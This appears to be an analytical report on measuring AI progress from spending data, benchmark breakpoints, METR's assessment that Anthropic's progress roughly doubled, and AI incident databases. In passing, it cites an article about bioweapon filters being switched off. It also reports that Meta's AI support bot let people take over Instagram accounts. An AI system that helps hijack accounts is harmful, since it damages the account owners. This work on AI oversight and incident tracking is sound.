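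Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a business as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the share was 56.8% in October 2026. The US Census Bureau instead asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and 19.8% had in the period ending 3 May. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares these figures and attributes the differences to who is in each sample and what counts as use. Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses, and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, so part of any rise across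 that date comes from the new wording.

Company revenue includes the cloud sales and subscriptions that the other sources miss, but it reflects relatively few buyers. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these businesses are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm overall spends $16.32. Revenue therefore mainly measures how useful AI is to a small group of technical companies.

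### Do people pay for what works?

A payment shows that someone expected the product to be useful. The buyer may be wrong, or may have bought subscriptions that staff rarely use. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any positive effect on earnings to AI, far below the share whose organisations used it. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra regards observed productivity as the ultimate real-world measure. Spending is only a proxy for productivity. Large, repeated payments are better evidence than a first subscription, because a company that pays $10,200 per employee every month has a strong reason to check what it gets for the money.

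A lack of use is weaker evidence. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) reasoned that if agents were working around the clock, business use of tokens would be spread more evenly over the week than other activity. Instead, it falls sharply at weekends, as corporate card spending does. This suggests that people still start most of the work, but it doesn't show how long an agent can continue without them. In Anthropic's June data, the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article had one human prompt, compared with 13 exchanges in the company's chat products.

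### Do they switch quickly?

Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, and some do. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was soon gaining market share on the platform.

Businesses more often add a supplier than replace one. In October, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, although only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. When a customer keeps both suppliers, adoption figures don't show which model it prefers. The longer trend is more informative. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes OpenAI's share levelling off after most of 2025, while Anthropic's rose sharply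 in early 2026 and overtook it.

Revenue trends are also easy to attribute to the wrong model. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, and Forlini relays a report that partly attributes this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But that model came out in mid-November, so it can't explain a weak October. GPT-6.2 Astra also has one of the two highest ECI scores, so anyone who relied on revenue would have missed a capable new model, at least in its first two weeks.

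### What else changes spending?

Spending equals the number of tokens bought times their price, so it can understate growth in use when prices fall. Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in October. Businesses' spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic that month. If both companies' prices fell by the average, their customers bought 29% and 27% more tokens, respectively (1.021/0.79 ≈ 1.29 and 1.005/0.79 ≈ 1.27). Token counts would therefore suggest a much larger gain in AI's usefulness than spending does. A move to weaker models probably doesn't explain the lower price, because the most capable models' share of spending rose slightly.

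AI progress can reduce revenue. Kharazian (2026) argued in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheap, capable models were pushing spending down. Some of these models also need fewer tokens for the same job.

Spending data omit free products. The FRED Blog notes that Ramp's figures exclude free tools such as Google's Gemini and AI features built into other software. Todd also left Gemini out of the revenue totals, because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Even if Gemini became the best model in the world, it would affect those totals only by taking customers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

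Computing power limits how much AI companies can sell. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing as fast as it had in early 2026, because there weren't enough chips to serve the demand. The price of renting computing power, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. While a company is short of chips, its revenue depends on how many it can get, and a new data centre can raise sales without any change in the model.

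The effect of marketing is harder to isolate. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose 2.2 percentage points to 6.3% in October. Kharazian credits both its coding product and the attention drawn by a popular consumer agent, but the adoption figure doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's revenue also includes a growing amount from advertisers, who pay for an audience.

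Slow adoption may be the most serious problem, because usage can keep growing long after a capability appears. In *An update on AI's most important number* (Epoch AI, 2026), You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. Customer support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. This could be because models became good enough or cheap enough for the work over the summer, or because companies finished their trials.

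### Faster total growth without a faster firm

Todd used revenue to ask whether AI progress was accelerating. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Todd pointed out that total growth would speed up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total.

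Two invented firms show the effect. Firm A's revenue triples every year and firm B's rises tenfold.

| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7x |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9x |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9x |

Each year's total growth is the average of the two firms' growth, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year:

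growth of total = (A's share × 3) + (B's share × 10)

B's share at the start of each year rises from 10% to 27% to 55%, so the average moves towards 10 although neither firm's growth speeds up. Total growth can rise even if both firms' growth slows. If A had grown only 2.8-fold in year 3 and B only 8-fold, the total would still have grown 5.7-fold, faster than the year before.

The same formula shows how much of the 2026 increase came from the changing mix. OpenAI began the year with about $20 billion in annualised revenue and Anthropic with $9 billion. Epoch AI estimated that they had been growing 3.4-fold and tenfold a year, respectively. At those rates, the total would have grown (20 × 3.4 + 9 × 10)/29 ≈ 5.4-fold. You and Bye found that by August it was growing at 7.5-fold a year, so the mix explains only part of the increase. The rest came from faster growth at Anthropic, whose revenue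 rose from $9 billion to $65 billion by the end of July, a rate of about thirtyfold a year. OpenAI's growth did not speed up. Its revenue roughly doubled in eight months, a rate of a little under threefold a year.

One company's sales did accelerate, but the acceleration doesn't seem to have lasted. Todd had asked whether Anthropic would stay near its tenfold trend or slow to OpenAI's pace once it had caught up. Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. Going from $65 billion to $100 billion in five months would mean growing about 2.8-fold a year, close to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic had also been through a slower period after July 2025, when its growth fell to sevenfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

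### OpenAI's $70 billion becomes $50 billion

Most of these figures are annualised run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Forlini notes that a company may scale up from a quarter, a month or even a single day. A run rate is itself a kind of nowcast of the revenue a company later records in its accounts.

Anthropic's reported run rate roughly matches the revenue it later disclosed. Todd reported that the run rate grew at 81-fold a year in the first quarter of 2026, tripling from $9 billion to about $27 billion. If growth was smooth, the run rate averaged (27 − 9)/ln 3 ≈ $16.4 billion a year, which implies revenue of $4.1 billion for the quarter. The company's filing for its stock market listing gave revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Subtracting the $11.5 billion that Reuters reported for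 the second quarter leaves $4.8 billion for the first, so the run rates were about 15% too low.

OpenAI's figure did much worse. On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that its annualised revenue was approaching $70 billion, and other outlets published similar figures. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. OpenAI had calculated the higher figure by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies, and the drop did not reflect any loss of customers. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

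The two methods have no standard conversion factor. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If sales through them are still half of its revenue, deducting the partners' cut would lower its revenue figure by about 8%. OpenAI's figure fell by 29%.

The larger figure, $70 billion, is useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic but misleading in a series of OpenAI's own results. OpenAI's run rate was just over $40 billion in late August, according to You and Bye. Adding $70 billion to that series would show growth of up to 75% in about a month, while adding $50 billion would show at most 25%. The $70 billion figure also fits poorly with later quarterly results. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter and about 50% more in the third, or roughly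 $10 billion. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than two average months of the second quarter.

Outside trackers offer some protection against such errors. The data vendor TickerTrends (2026) estimated OpenAI's run rate on 24 September at $50.4 billion, within about 1% of the restated figure. But its estimate for 25 November, $56.3 billion, was about 12% above the reported figure. TickerTrends published both estimates on 4 December, after the news, so they don't show that it would have got September right at the time.

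### Timing a capability, and measuring it

Usage data are best at showing when a capability became useful enough to buy. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022. After it launched ChatGPT and then GPT-4, its annualised revenue reached $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have passed a similar threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to You and Bye. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. That increase dates the change to within a few months but doesn't show which model was responsible, because Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 that quarter.

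Revenue is a much worse guide to the size of the improvement. On METR's revised figures, Opus 4.5's time horizon was only 1.5 times GPT-5's. A modest improvement can still increase sales enormously if it makes the product worth buying for many more customers.

Todd estimates that Claude can attempt a one-hour coding task for about $0.30, while a person would cost $30. Suppose that checking the result costs $15, and that the customer must pay a person the full $30 whenever the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of trying it first is:

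0.30 + 15 + (1 − p) × 30

This is less than $30 when p is above 51%. If a model improves from 48% to 54%, this customer therefore goes from buying no attempts to buying one for every such task, although the saving is only $0.90 a task. If the success rate later rises to 90%, the saving grows to $11.70 a task, but the AI company sells no more attempts because the customer already buys one for every task. Total revenue combines many customers with different break-even points, so its growth depends on how many of them a new model moves past their break-even point. None of the usage or spending data measure that number.

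## Combining the evidence to estimate whether progress has sped up

The growth of total AI revenue can speed up even when no single company's growth does, so an upward bend in one trend doesn't prove that AI progress has sped up. A change in pace is also harder to estimate than a level, because estimating a level takes one score, a rate takes two, and a change in rate takes at least three, and each score adds error. To detect a change before it is obvious, an analyst can test one series for a break or combine several kinds of evidence that would each be too weak alone.

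### One line or two

A breakpoint test compares two descriptions of the same data. In the simpler one, the best available score C rises along a single straight line. In the other, the line changes slope at some date τ:

one line: C(t) = a + b·t

broken line: C(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The analyst fits the line by least squares for each possible date τ and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The size of the acceleration is the ratio (b + c)/b.

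Suppose an index has the values 101, 101, 104, 107, 107, 112, 117, 119 and 124 in nine successive quarters. A break in the trend fits best at the fifth quarter.

| | One line | Broken line |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (points per quarter) | 2.95 | 1.89, then 4.01 |
| Sum of squared errors | 23.4 | 5.8 |
| Number of coefficients | 2 | 4 |
| BIC | 13.0 | 4.8 |

The broken line always fits at least as well as the single line, because it becomes the single line when c is zero. A fair comparison must therefore penalise the extra coefficients. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this. It equals n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln(n), where n is the number of readings, SSE the sum of squared errors and k the number of coefficients, and a lower value is better. Here the broken line, with an acceleration of 2.1, has a clearly lower BIC.

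An analyst with only the first six readings would have learned much less. The BIC would be 4.4 for the single line and 4.1 for the broken one, which are nearly equal. With only one reading after the break, the broken line can bend to fit that reading whether it reflects a new trend or noise.

### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the models that set a new record on their capability scale when they came out. The test placed a break in the trend in April 2024. The frontier gained 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 afterwards, or roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the public ECI scale. Ho and colleagues had decided to count only a ratio above 2 as a detected acceleration, and the ratio here, about 1.95, fell just short.

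They found this break in hindsight. To learn how soon the method would detect a new one, they generated artificial benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With a moderate amount of noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

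The method also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and that the method never misses a real doubling. In 100 such cases, the method would give 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm raises the chance only to 40%. A second alarm, from an index with the same error rate but unrelated errors, would raise it to 63%. If the same fault would set off both alarms, the second adds no evidence. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm.

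Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for that other evidence in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It compared the curves mainly by how well they predicted later data, rather than by the BIC. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

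Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any one measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate. More frequent model releases can make record scores seem to rise faster, so Epoch also interpolated between releases, which did not change the overall conclusion.

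The cause of the 2024 speedup matters for nowcasting because it affects how long the faster pace should last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a large share of computing budgets. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November also works out to almost exactly tenfold a year. There is no sign of a slowdown yet, although METR had changed its tasks by November.

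### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to estimate a change in the pace of AI progress from many kinds of evidence. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR spent 12 August to 29 October at the company, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says the evidence also included employee surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

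Information about internal models was the most valuable part of this access. METR did not try the models itself, but it saw their benchmark scores. It also learned when each one became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR can use that date to place a model the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one such model, Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

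| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The earlier pace is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR got the range from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how task difficulty varies, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. That wider range better reflects how much the benchmark scores alone can establish.

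Most of the team settled on an overall judgement of about 2 by considering all the evidence, including some that METR could not publish, rather than by calculating it from the other rows. METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports the same central figure and the same restriction to "well specified tasks".

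METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI.

The reasoning behind the two conclusions can be set out in five steps:

1. AECI measures capability on well-specified tasks, and a gain of one point represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.
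2. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points about 1.9 times as fast as before.
3. This is a lasting change in the trend and not one unusually large jump.
4. Training compute did not start growing faster, so it did not cause the change.
5. AI now helps Anthropic's researchers enough to explain most of the current acceleration, and no other cause explains as much.

METR was confident about training compute because it had seen the company's figures. The interviews support the idea that AI helps. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

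### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview was so much stronger than Anthropic's earlier models that it could have produced the apparent speed-up by itself. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and the same pace before and after it. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. METR also found a lasting change more plausible after including the newer unreleased models.

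A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. In a version with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the faster slope started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it. dprkay thinks the pace is now about double but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. These are informal refits of a few noisy points, but they suggest that a jump accounts for only part of the acceleration.

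*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's page of short posts that now includes a response to METR's assessment, proposes a different explanation. In ordinary ECI scores, the industry's 2024 speedup was a speedup at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models show no speedup in 2024 but a similar one, also about twofold, in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but it isn't. Instead, each company has sped up once. On this view, Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI's.

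METR's estimate for all developers fits this explanation fairly well. If much of the change was Anthropic catching up, adding the other companies' models should shrink it, and the estimate does fall from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The slopes fit nostalgebraist's explanation less well. dprkay reads the new AECI trend as 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old one, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. Ho and colleagues estimate that the whole frontier gained about 16 ECI points a year after April 2024. If the points on the two indices are about the same size, Anthropic was already keeping up with the industry's faster pace before its own break, and has since improved much faster. nostalgebraist allows for some of this, since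 Anthropic had been slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's break. The two indices also use different benchmarks, so the comparison is rough.

METR partly agrees about the timing. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. One of the researchers it interviewed preferred a different, non-AI explanation for the acceleration, which Anthropic redacted. In *Updates from METR report*, a discussion of how AI progress might feed on itself, Davidson (2026) points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to accept that progress became easier for some other reason, such as reinforcement learning. The doubt therefore applies to the 80% and doesn't change the estimate of the pace.

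### Several indicators, one fault

The break Ho and colleagues found, Epoch's three accelerating measures, Anthropic's AECI and the impressions of Anthropic's staff all suggest that progress has sped up. Together they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a single fault could affect most of them.

The statistics of averaging show how much this matters. Suppose k indicators each have a typical error s, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is:

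s · √( (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) / k )

If four estimates of the acceleration each have a typical error of 0.4, and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 0.20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has a typical error of 0.35, which is hardly better than a single estimate. Adding more indicators of the same kind would not help much, because the error cannot fall below 0.4 × √0.7 ≈ 0.33.

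The most likely source of shared error is training on tasks that a program can grade. This training raises scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, which feed into the ECI, the AECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in these subjects, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. WeirdML illustrates this concern. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and progress on it followed a single straight line. But Epoch adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest break in the trend could have gone unnoticed.

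Another problem with AECI is that Anthropic chooses its internal benchmarks. A company that uses a benchmark to decide what to improve will probably improve faster on that benchmark than on others. The tests are also getting too easy, a weakness METR lists for its own estimate. dprkay suspects that indices of this kind may tend towards straight lines, because benchmark developers and model developers respond to each other's latest work.

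Time horizons have another distortion. Nguyen and Fithian found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, and the best models' horizons were passing through that range in 2024. Horizons would therefore have grown unusually fast in that period even if ability had improved at a steady pace. Ho and colleagues cite the apparent shortening of METR's doubling time in 2024, from seven months to four, as consistent with their own break, but some of that agreement may come from this distortion.

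METR responds to the common-fault objection by limiting its claim and using evidence besides benchmarks. It estimates the pace only for well-specified tasks and says that the link to broader real-world capability is uncertain. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October, but METR treated this as very loose evidence and gave it little weight. METR's response seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend more on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

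### What Anthropic redacted

METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether a finding depended on them. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

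Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than its public argument about AECI but wasn't allowed to make it. That may be so, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. So even the people who saw the redacted evidence don't seem to have found it conclusive.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive. METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict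 reviewed this person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Anthropic has incentives both for and against concluding that progress has sped up. Faster progress should appeal to investors in a stock market listing, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold in its safety policy.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

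In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra used the result to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. METR did not measure this speedup directly.

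Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total is now four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress would have sped up by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are uncertain.

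Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's model the two matter equally, so if computing power stays fixed, output rises with the square root of labour. Tripling algorithmic progress would then take 3² = 9 times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster. Cotra therefore puts the labour uplift today at perhaps 10x, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

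Cotra notes that this lines up surprisingly well with the 12x that the staff reported. The agreement deserves little weight, because the result depends heavily on the exponent. Under the formula that raises researcher uplift to the power of 0.55, an uplift of only about 3.5x would double the pace, and a true 12x uplift would almost quadruple it. Self-reported speedups were also much too high in the one trial that could check them.

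Mowshowitz had expected something like METR's finding, revised his forecast only slightly, and was more surprised by other people's surprise than by the result. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, although the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5 about six weeks before the assessment. The two readings are compatible, since the same evidence should change a forecast less when that forecast was already close to the result.

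### Just under two in August

Anthropic had published its own estimate three months earlier, in its August 2026 risk report. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report covered the period up to 15 July, and Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development (R&D) as low, but with noticeably less confidence than in February because models had become too capable for the best tests.

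The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

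The number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company must treat its models as more dangerous. According to Cotra, a threshold for dramatic acceleration applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR had reviewed the risk report and found it plausible that the mid-July models were already past the early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its listing documents in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

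These statements differ less about the facts than they appear to. Estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same, and no available method can tell them apart when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. The public wording reduced an uncertain estimate near the threshold to a claim about which side it was on. A probability of having crossed the threshold would have been more informative and would have let others score Anthropic's judgement later.

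METR (2026) had already raised this issue in its review of the February report, objecting that Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before then. Because the staff survey was weak evidence, METR also asked the company to report evidence that would serve as a leading indicator of progress. The August report addressed acceleration directly, but most readers could not see the indicator that came out at 1.97.

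### Weights from a model and weights from judgement

A fitted model weights each indicator by how accurate it has been in past cases. In the simplest scheme, the weight is proportional to one divided by the indicator's average squared error. If one indicator has typically missed by 0.2 and another by 0.4, the weights are 80% and 20%. Readings of 2.0 and 1.4 then combine to 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.88. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. The indicators' errors can be correlated, as long as the model accounts for this.

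This works for economic growth, where Giannone and colleagues had many quarters of official figures to learn from. It can't yet work for AI acceleration, because no official series measures the true pace of progress and the record contains perhaps two breaks, one in 2024 and one in late 2025. Two cases are too few to estimate how far to trust a Slack poll relative to AECI.

METR therefore had to use judgement, which makes it possible to include interviews and one-off observations and to discount two indicators that share a fault. But outsiders can't see the weights. A plain average of METR's main AECI estimate and its estimate for all developers would be 1.65, yet the overall judgement was about 2. The team must have given the lower figure little weight or seen other evidence for a higher one, and readers can't tell how much each mattered. The team was not unanimous, although its members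 had seen the same material.

Forecasters could partly address this by writing down in advance how far each possible reading of an indicator would move their estimate, much as the Atlanta Fed freezes GDPNow's code before the quarter's data come in. They could then at least learn from their errors.

### Indicators to watch

Some proposed indicators depend much less on benchmarks than AECI does. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush's METR note *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) uses public counts of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. dprkay lists several inputs to research that could explain past progress or limit future progress. Others have used output or sales as indicators.

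| Indicator | Source | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms | METR | More people or money devoted to the search |
| Number of capability researchers | dprkay | Differences in skill between old and new staff |
| Tokens spent per researcher | dprkay | Prices, and wasteful use |
| Share of training compute spent on reinforcement learning | dprkay | Changes in what companies count as training |
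| Lines of code merged per person | Kwa | Longer programs and less useful code |
| Revenue of AI companies | Todd | Prices, accounting and slow adoption |

The number of researchers is probably the most useful addition, because hiring is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for faster progress. dprkay guesses that the number grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. If Anthropic's research staff had started growing much faster in late 2025, hiring could account for some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. METR saw the headcount data, but publishing the headcount over time would let others check.

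Spending on tokens is more useful as a sign of an approaching limit. dprkay cites OpenAI data showing that the researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by 15 August, roughly double the 10 July figure. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable. Slower growth in this spending could show earlier than any benchmark that AI's contribution was levelling off.

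The share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning could help decide between the competing explanations. dprkay thinks this share is already very high and perhaps impossible to double again. If Anthropic's break was mainly a late gain from reinforcement learning, its progress should hold steady or slow down as the share stops rising. If AI assistance is now the main cause, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same rate. A steady pace would fit either explanation, but a further clear acceleration would be difficult to explain as a late gain from reinforcement learning.

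## What AI incident databases record, and correcting for late reports

Most of the evidence on AI harm comes from lists of events that somebody noticed and wrote about. To nowcast from such a list, an analyst has to know which events qualify and how many recent ones are still missing. The incident count for a given month can keep growing for years, whereas a METR time horizon is complete when it is published, though METR may later revise it.

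### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, took more than 18 months to agree on a definition of an AI incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the harm hasn't happened but plausibly could, the event is an AI hazard.

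The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The harm only has to be alleged, so editors can add an event before anyone has established that AI caused it. Near harm also counts, so the database includes Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8). Under the OECD's definition, a car that runs a red light and hits nobody would be a hazard rather than an incident.

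A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts in May 2026. The flaw in the bot was a vulnerability, and releasing the flawed bot to the public created a hazard. The takeovers were an incident, and each article about them was a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a similar sequence, from a dangerous condition in a system, to its exposure to the outside world, to an event that causes or nearly causes harm. Wei and Heim call the dangerous condition itself a hazard, so writers may mean different things by the word.

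Counting reports instead of incidents would give some technologies too much weight. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, found 565 reports on 75 self-driving car incidents in AIID (7.5 per incident) and 1,114 reports on 296 deepfake incidents (3.8 per incident). The number of reports can therefore rise just because journalists write more about one crash.

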